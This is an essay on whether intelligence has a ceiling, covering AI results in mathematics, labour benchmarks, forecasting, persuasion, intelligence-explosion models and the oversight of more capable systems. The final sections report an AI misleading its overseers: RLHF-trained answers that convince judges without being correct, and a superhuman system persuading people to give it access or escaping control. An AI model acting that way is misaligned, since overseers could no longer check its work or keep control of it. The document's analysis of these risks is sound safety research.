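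Headroom is usually hard to measure because nobody knows the best possible result. Matrix multiplication is now an exception, since OpenAI has proved that the best possible exponent is 2.25. The table shows how much of the possible improvement over the schoolbook method each record had achieved.

| Date | Best exponent | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | 3 | 0% |
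| 1969 | 2.807 | 26% |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 83.3% |
| 2024 | 2.3713 | 83.8% |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 100% |

Between 1990 and 2024, people gained about half a percentage point, although a sixth of the improvement was still available. A long period with little progress is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, admits in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he never considered that someone might prove 2.25 optimal. The exponent measures mathematical progress better than practical progress, though, because methods like these are usually faster only for matrices too large for any computer to handle.

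Two other results from 2026 are better known. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs in a finite set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how closely the primes follow their expected distribution. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Volunteers certified it the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

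TheoPhysEval (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) is a test of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. On this kind of calculation, the model is at least as good as the experts who set the questions, and much faster. But the questions were already well defined, and a large part of a physicist's job is finding questions worth answering.

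### Failed attempts and human help

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades.

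OpenAI also disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

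A 6% success rate is remarkable for problems that nobody had solved before, but the solved problems may be ones that suit AI especially well. For example, a solution may use techniques from a combination of subjects that few people know. If a company tries thousands of problems and announces its successes, its model will seem better at mathematics than it would on a random sample.

Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had so often named it in advance as a warning sign (comment quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This is a good answer to the charge that AI only solves problems that happen to suit it, but it leaves open how many other famous problems the companies have tried without success. P versus NP is still unsolved, and Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head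 that Wears the Crown*, 2026).

Human contributions also varied a lot. Quanta Magazine contrasted OpenAI's single prompts with Alpöge's months of expert guidance, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem, before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The Riemann proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert can do with AI than of what AI can do alone. For the Jacobian conjecture, Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026).

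In some cases, people contributed very little. In November, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster method for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points in a network. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Aaronson mentions that his wife, Dana, had spent about two years on this problem.

The amount of computing power matters too. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids, using 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, that's 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person, so a large research group is a fairer comparison than a single mathematician. Earlier work by people also helped. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) mentions that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster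 had made progress on related problems by extending a research programme begun by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

Wrong proofs seem to be a smaller problem than selection. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observes that researchers have retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate but have not had to retract any that had one.

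### Freelance projects and robots

Most paid work has no equivalent of a proof checker. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work on the same project, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

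A typical professional would probably score somewhere above 50% on this index, not 100%. If two equally good freelancers did every project and the evaluators never called a tie, each would match or beat the other half the time. Ties would raise both scores. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is still below human level, but closer to it than it might seem.

The median adult would probably fail nearly all of these projects, since most people have never designed a building or animated a film. The same score is therefore below human level or far above it, depending on which people the model is compared with. The index leaves out work that requires a lot of discussion with a client or a team, which may be harder for AI.

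On physical tasks, AI systems are usually compared with ordinary adults. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. Most adults control their own bodies far more reliably, although a person who had to steer a robot by typing commands might also struggle.

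The roboticist Hans Moravec described this weakness in the 1980s, when he observed that it is easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people may be much closer to the best possible performance in them than in mathematics. Language models also learn mostly from text, and people rarely write down how they keep their balance.

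### Forecasting and persuasion

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will far surpass people on relatively few real-world tasks. Chess is one, because people's limited speed and memory are serious handicaps there. But they think chance limits performance on many other tasks, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

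The usual measure of forecasting accuracy, the Brier score, shows how chance can create a ceiling. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If an event really has an 80% chance of happening, the best possible forecaster says 80% and gets an average score of

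$$0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$$

A more intelligent forecaster could improve on this only by finding information that moves the probability closer to 0 or 100%. No one knows how much of that information human forecasters miss, so no one knows how close they are to the limit.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Lower scores are better. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Extrapolating the trend, the institute estimated that models would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants.

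These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they don't show whether the limit is just above human level or far above it, because models were still catching up with the best people in 2025. The prediction would gain support if models drew level and then stopped improving, while a wide lead over teams of superforecasters would count strongly against it.

The evidence on persuasion fits the prediction less well. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 was given basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, its odds of bringing the opponent closer to its side were 81% higher than a human debater's. Without the details, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

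Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing persuasion against people's own interests. They paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader argued for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. People chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, who could earn a bonus for success. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than professional salespeople or negotiators, and the quiz takers risked only a small bonus, which is very different from giving away their savings.

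More capable models don't seem to be much more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model with ten times as much compute made it less than two percentage points more persuasive on average. Training it specifically to persuade had a larger effect, making it up to 51% more persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, which were more often false than those of less persuasive models. AI seems to be better than ordinary people at persuasion in short conversations, but we can't yet say whether it is far better than skilled persuaders when the stakes are high.

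The mathematics results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's general view, because luck plays no part in whether a proof is correct. But they suggest that AI has a lot of room to outperform people in more than chess and a few similar games. The same may be true of writing software, designing chips and finding security flaws, since people can often test the results and skill matters more than luck.

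### How long AI stayed in the human range

If human intelligence were near a ceiling, we might expect AI to improve quickly until it matched the best people and then slow down. AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in several domains.

| Domain | Range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best human | about 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best human | more than 30 years |
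| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Beginner to top professional | about 21 years |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained to trained person | about 3 years |

Programs didn't plateau at human level in any of these games. Chess programs kept improving after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and the best human players now have no realistic chance against a program on an ordinary phone. In Go, AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol about a year and a half earlier. Photo-labelling tests are less informative because people wrote the answer key, so a model that disagrees with the key loses marks even when it's right.

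In mathematics, AI moved through the human range much faster. Leech and colleagues note that five years ago all AI systems struggled with simple school word problems. General models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 they solved problems that whole research fields had failed to solve. Experts didn't expect this. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of his proofs and check them. He admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs within five years. Mowshowitz points out that in July 2026 forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and that just before the proof appeared they expected it in about 2035.

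Much of the difference between five years and 49 comes from money and hardware. Chess programmers in the 1960s worked in small groups with computers far weaker than a modern watch, while the companies behind today's models spend billions. The lack of a slowdown is more informative than the speed. AI learned much of its mathematics from human writing, so if human examples or human ability imposed a ceiling, we might have expected progress to stall around the olympiad gold medal.

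### Reading a jagged profile

Today's best systems can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis but fail more than a third of the time at controlling a simulated robot. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* contrasts this with familiar intelligence, which combines strengths and weaknesses in the ways we know from people. We can safely infer that a person who can prove a deep theorem can also count the letters in a word, but a strange intelligence can have either ability without the other.

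This means that an absurd mistake doesn't show that a system lacks great ability elsewhere, even though the same mistake by a person might. Critics of AI often overlook this. Enthusiasts often overlook that a brilliant result, such as a very high score on an IQ test, doesn't show that the system is good at the other things that high-scoring people can usually do.

An AI system's profile of abilities looks jagged partly because we measure it against human performance. If we scaled every task so that a language model scored 100, people's profile would look jagged instead. They would score thousands on loading a dishwasher and almost nothing on reading a thousand pages in a minute.

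For practical work, however, an AI's weakest abilities can matter more than its average. Suppose a job has ten parts that take equal time, and AI can do nine of them instantly but can't do the tenth. A person still has to do that part, so the job gets at most ten times faster, even if the AI is superhuman at the other nine. If AI then learns the last part, the gain could suddenly become much larger.

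### Whether AI already has human-level intelligence

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current AI systems have human-level general intelligence. They think people resist this conclusion because their bar for general intelligence is too high. In their view, it doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike mind, since no person is perfect or has mastered every subject, and an alien could be intelligent without resembling us. It doesn't require superintelligence either.

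Chen and colleagues argue that we attribute general intelligence to other people on much less evidence than we have for language models. These models hold conversations, pass exams in many subjects, write working programs and solve olympiad problems. In a 2025 version of the Turing test, judges chatted with a person and a machine and then said which was which. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

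They also respond to common objections. They answer the claim that language models only recombine their training data by saying that the models solve new problems, and the open problems that models solved in 2026 have made this reply much stronger. They answer the objection that AI has no body by saying that we wouldn't deny intelligence to someone who could communicate only through a computer. They don't think models have to learn as efficiently as people do, because only the resulting ability matters.

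The Turing test is the weakest part of this evidence. The conversations lasted five minutes, and GPT-4.5 did so well only when the researchers told it to adopt a particular persona. Judges who rely on tone and slang are testing how human a system seems more than how intelligent it is.

In early 2026, AI systems matched freelancers on no more than a few per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. These low scores are a weak objection, because most people couldn't do those projects either, and Chen and colleagues claim only that AI has the general intelligence of a person, not the skills of every professional.

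The lack of lasting learning is a more serious difficulty. A person who can't do a freelancer's job today could learn it over a few years of practice and retain what they learned. A language model can learn a lot within one task, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it usually keeps only what it writes down unless a developer trains it again. Whether this rules out general intelligence depends on whether the term means being able to do many things or being able to learn them, and better test results won't settle which meaning to use.

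## Forecasts of AI progress beyond human level

Forecasts of AI progress depend on assumptions about whether intelligence has a ceiling and how general it is. A ceiling would eventually make progress level off, but possibly not until long after AI had passed people. For example, a measure of ability that can never pass 1,000 could at first grow almost as fast as one that starts at 1 and doubles every year.

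| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

Real measurements after five years probably couldn't tell these curves apart. If human level were 20, AI would already have passed it on both.

Specialisation would make progress uneven, since people would still have to do whatever AI couldn't. If their share of research work fell from 10% to 1%, the maximum speed-up would rise from ten times to 100 times. When that share is small, a slight error in estimating it can therefore lead to a large error in forecasting the speed of progress.

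### Growth in effective compute

Genewein and colleagues base their forecast on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.5 times a year, that investment in hardware grows 2.5 times, and that algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

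They round this down to 10 times a year. At that rate, effective compute would be 10 billion times greater after ten years. For each copy of an AI system that a company can run today, it could then run 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large ones over a decade. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve sixfold each year, which would make the total improvement 22.5-fold a year and about 33 trillion-fold over ten years.

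Investment is the factor least likely to keep growing at its present rate. If spending started at $100 billion a year and grew 2.5 times annually, it would reach about $950 trillion a year after ten years, roughly eight times the world's current economic output. But the cost of a fixed task would keep falling even if investment stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware and algorithms alone cut it by a factor of at least four each year. At a factor of four, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

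None of this shows how capable the systems will be. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so the figure shows how quickly the computation needed for known abilities falls. If every tenfold increase in effective compute added the same small step in ability, progress would be steady and perhaps slow. If ability grew in proportion to effective compute, it too would increase tenfold every year. Genewein and colleagues think either outcome, or anything in between, is possible.

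### Four routes beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all happen at once.

The first route to AI beyond human level is to keep scaling up models, data and computing power. It is the easiest to forecast because researchers can extrapolate from past results. But extra computing power helps little without a good way to use it. Even in chess, brute-force search fails without methods for ignoring bad moves.

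The second is a new paradigm, such as a different kind of network or analogue hardware. Nobody can extrapolate a trend for an invention that doesn't exist yet. Smaller changes are easier to anticipate, and many researchers are already trying to give models better memory and the ability to keep learning after training.

In the third, many AGI systems form a collective that is far more capable than any one of them. For example, an AI chief executive could talk to every employee instead of depending on layers of managers. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they may gain less from working together than people with different backgrounds do. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that large groups of agents will bring dramatic gains.

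The fourth is recursive improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. It could improve the code and chip designs, produce better training data, or divide work more efficiently among specialists. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the division of work with Einstein, who couldn't have developed general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food.

They also list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress:

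| Friction | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, self-play and data that AI generates |
| Chips, energy and money can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient systems |
| Neural networks trained by current methods aren't enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder as easy ideas run out | More and better AI researchers |
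| AI can't form new concepts of its own | Learning by interacting with the world; large collectives |
| Nobody can evaluate work beyond human ability | AI help with evaluation |
| Governments or companies deliberately slow down | Economic pressure and international competition |

Only some of these obstacles would be likely to stop AI near human level in particular. An energy shortage could halt progress at any level, whereas a lack of new concepts or reliable evaluation would matter most once AI had learned what people could teach it.

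Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, raised the concern about concepts. He doubts that a model trained only on writing from before Newton could work out general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. AI's mathematical results in 2026 show that it can find things people missed, but they don't fully answer his doubt. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, for example, relied on a very old technique. AlphaZero is a better counterexample because it learned to play without human games, but it had the exact rules and could play as many practice games as it needed.

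### A simple model of self-improvement

Recursive improvement could speed up over time or fizzle out. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the main issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a system gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. The simplest model is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^p$$

Here A is the system's capability, the left-hand side is its growth rate, and c sets the initial pace. The power p determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of A takes 2⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the total times are:

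| p | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 years | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 0.1 | 4.4 years | 7.5 years | 11.2 years |
| 0 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.1 | 5.8 years | 13.9 years | 41.8 years |
| −0.5 | 11.2 years | 75 years | 2,470 years |

When p is positive, doubling times shrink so quickly that capability would become infinite in a finite time, about 3.4 years in the first row. That can't happen, so p must eventually fall. When p is negative, AI keeps improving itself but more and more slowly, so self-improvement doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion.

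The first five doublings take 4.4 years when p is 0.1 and 5.8 years when it is −0.1. With noisy data, it would be hard to tell early which side of the threshold we were on.

### The September 2026 warning

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers warned that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*.

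Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of its research completed by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day, which gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

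Chan and colleagues use a version of the model above, in which p is λ − β, to work out whether such a workforce would cause an explosion. Here λ measures how much faster research goes with more researchers, and β measures how much harder further improvements become. They define the returns to research as r = λ/β. If r is 1.5, each doubling of research effort eventually produces 1.5 doublings of software quality. Once AI does all the research, better software means more research effort, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

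Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals included values below 1. The average estimates were 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so p is 0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

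A λ of 1.40 seems high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers often duplicate each other's work. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden also estimated r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their central value was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought that full automation would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one (about a 60% chance), but gave only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. (Davidson is also an author of the warning, so the two aren't fully independent.)

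The historical data may overstate r, because computing power was growing quickly at the same time and may have caused some of the improvement in software. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, so they may instead understate r.

### Naam's and Thorstad's objections

Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of other technologies, but thinks ideas are getting harder to find and each further gain takes far more resources. Better AI may be needed just to keep progress at its present rate.

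*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes a model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues that gives a smaller shortfall. In this model, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to increase research effort by about 15% for progress to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase at 9%, so the feedback loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong. Chan and colleagues agree that AI hasn't yet reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Both estimates of the shortfall come from laboratories where people still do much of the work, so they may not hold after full automation.

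Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. In November, however, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made about two years' progress on benchmarks in one year, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the most useful evidence, and that METR acknowledged substantial uncertainty. The finding still counts against Naam's claim. But it doesn't show that r is above 1, because AI can speed up research once without making each later improvement come faster than the last.

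In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't provided enough evidence for it. This is a strong objection to the idea that intelligence will grow without limit, but a weaker one to Chan and colleagues, whose example needs r to stay above 1 for only about nine doublings.

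Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find. For example, keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But estimates of r already account for this through β. Genewein and colleagues add that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, it could run 18 times as many AI researchers after a little over a year. Those researchers would still need chips for their experiments.

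Thorstad's third argument, that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, is harder to answer. In the 17-month example, the ninth doubling would take about two weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers could repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow. Chan and colleagues also accept that an explosion driven by software alone may be impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

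Finally, Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale. Every 400 points on the Elo scale multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Self-improvement depends on how much more research a better system gets done, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

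Several critics accept that AI will keep improving itself. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, thinks self-improvement is real but doesn't expect it to cause a fast takeoff. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says the best sceptical arguments are about how fast and how far AI will progress, not its direction. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, expects AI to be far superhuman in most or all respects fairly soon, with or without an explosion. If r is below 1, AI could still far exceed human level, but people would have more time to prepare.

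### Whether skill at AI research is enough

Good's argument requires a machine that is skilled at designing machines, but perhaps not at much else. A system that specializes in AI research could be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this skill with eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, ran the experiments on one chip for up to 40 hours of computing time. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

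Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as this baseline (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37), which is like reaching the expert's final score in about 17 hours instead of 40. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores, regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The two trends can differ because improvements late in a run are often small. If the last 20 hours of a run add very little, a slightly better model can match the final score in half the time.

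The test leaves out choosing which problems to work on, an important part of research, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems. Most real research also has no precise score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the baseline, but four tasks were too few for a statistically significant result.

Choosing problems seems to be harder for AI than designing experiments. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI research proposals with what human researchers went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. But this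 comparison measures resemblance to human choices, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality and found none with a component new to the literature, but the human experts' submissions had none either. The tasks may not have required a new idea, or 40 hours may have been too little time to develop one.

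If the recent trend in efficiency also applied to real AI research, it would change some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model that includes researchers' skill at choosing experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their figure into it, the chance that improvements in this skill alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the skills they didn't measure are improving just as quickly.

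They made a similar calculation using the model by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI did all the research, progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range of assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took up more than about 30% of the budget. AI would therefore have to be good at nearly every part of AI research, including the parts where it is still weak.

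AI research is a narrow field compared with everything people do, but it includes programming, statistics, planning and judging which ideas are promising, so a system that mastered it would already be fairly general. Its successors might still be better at some fields than others. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems can test changes to software quickly, while progress in biology may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. An AI that specialized in AI research could therefore set off very rapid progress in programming and mathematics well before AI became superhuman at medicine.

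### How past forecasts fared

Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. Williams gives the example of a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. AI won gold in July 2025. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, wrote a scenario in 2021 for the years up to 2026 that has held up surprisingly well.

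This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of an imminent slowdown. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because talented students already win olympiad gold medals. Forecasters can also be too optimistic, as Good was when he expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

*Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027. Such dates depend heavily on which past trend the forecaster extends. The length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but roughly every three months since 2024. Going from one-day tasks to four-month projects would take about 6.4 doublings, or 19 months at the faster rate and 45 at the slower one.

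## How superhuman ability and generality change the risk

How dangerous AI will be depends partly on whether people can still check its work, which gets harder as its ability rises, and partly on how many kinds of harm it could do, which increases with the range of tasks it can do. Even a perfect forecast of when AI will far exceed people therefore wouldn't show how dangerous it will be.

### Four combinations of ability and breadth

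| System | Example | Harms that become possible | Safeguards that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, human level | A program that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist | The same mistake in thousands of hospitals | Experts check a sample of its work |
| General, human level | A digital office worker | Fraud or hacking by many copies at once | Audits, limited permissions |
| Narrow, far above human level | AlphaFold, a chess engine | Misuse by someone who wants what it produces | Tests of its results, control over who can use it |
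| General, far above human level | None yet | People permanently lose control of it | Proof checkers, isolation, good values if training can instil them |

A general system at human level is like a new employee, and companies already know how to limit the damage from employees who steal or make mistakes. Copying an AI system weakens some of these protections. Suppose a bank requires two people to approve each large payment, and each person approves 1 in 100 bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1 in 10,000 bad payments. Two copies of the same AI model may make exactly the same mistakes, and then the second approval adds nothing. Using models from different developers helps less than we might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one leaderboard, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the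 time.

People can't always tell why a strong chess engine selects a move, but this isn't dangerous. The engine can't stop anyone from switching off the computer, because nothing in its training concerned computers or switches. The main danger from narrow systems is what people do with the results, so the danger depends on the field.

Many safeguards would fail together against a system that was both general and far above human level. An auditor might not recognise a theft, and the system might persuade someone to give it access it shouldn't have. A proof checker would still work, but few real decisions come with a proof. Complete isolation would make the system useless, so somebody would eventually want to act on its advice.

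Today's leading models are much better at some tasks than at others, so they don't fit neatly into any row, and a safeguard that works for one task may fail for another.

### Supervising a more capable system

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but there is no quick way to check a business strategy or a million lines of code. People can make mistakes even on well-defined questions, and TheoPhysEval's human solutions contained errors. A model trained on those solutions would have learned to repeat the errors.

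Training a model to please its supervisors can also make the problem worse. In a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, people had a few minutes per question to judge a model's answers, both before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 on programming problems.

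OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns tested a possible solution in December 2023. They couldn't study people supervising a superhuman model, so they used a weak model to supervise a stronger one. First they trained the weak model on correct answers. They then trained the strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, and measured

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model's score} - \text{weak model's score}}{\text{score with correct answers} - \text{weak model's score}}$$

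Suppose a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 75% after learning from it. If the strong model would have scored 90% after learning from correct answers, it recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. The researchers think GPT-4 could already do the tasks, so the weak model's answers only had to show it which task to do. When they also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even where these differed from the weak model's, it recovered nearly 80%. But it usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the task closest to how companies train their products.

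The researchers gave two reasons the comparison may be too optimistic. GPT-4 had learned from a great deal of human writing, so it had probably seen people do similar tasks well, whereas no such examples exist for superhuman work. A future model might also be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so learn to reproduce them.

In 2025, Wen and another group of colleagues tested a method that doesn't need a supervisor. It searches for a set of answers in which the model can predict each one from the others. On several tasks, this worked as well as training on correct answers, and on a task where the model was already better than people, it worked better than training on human answers. But the method can draw out only ideas that already stand out to the model. When the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance.

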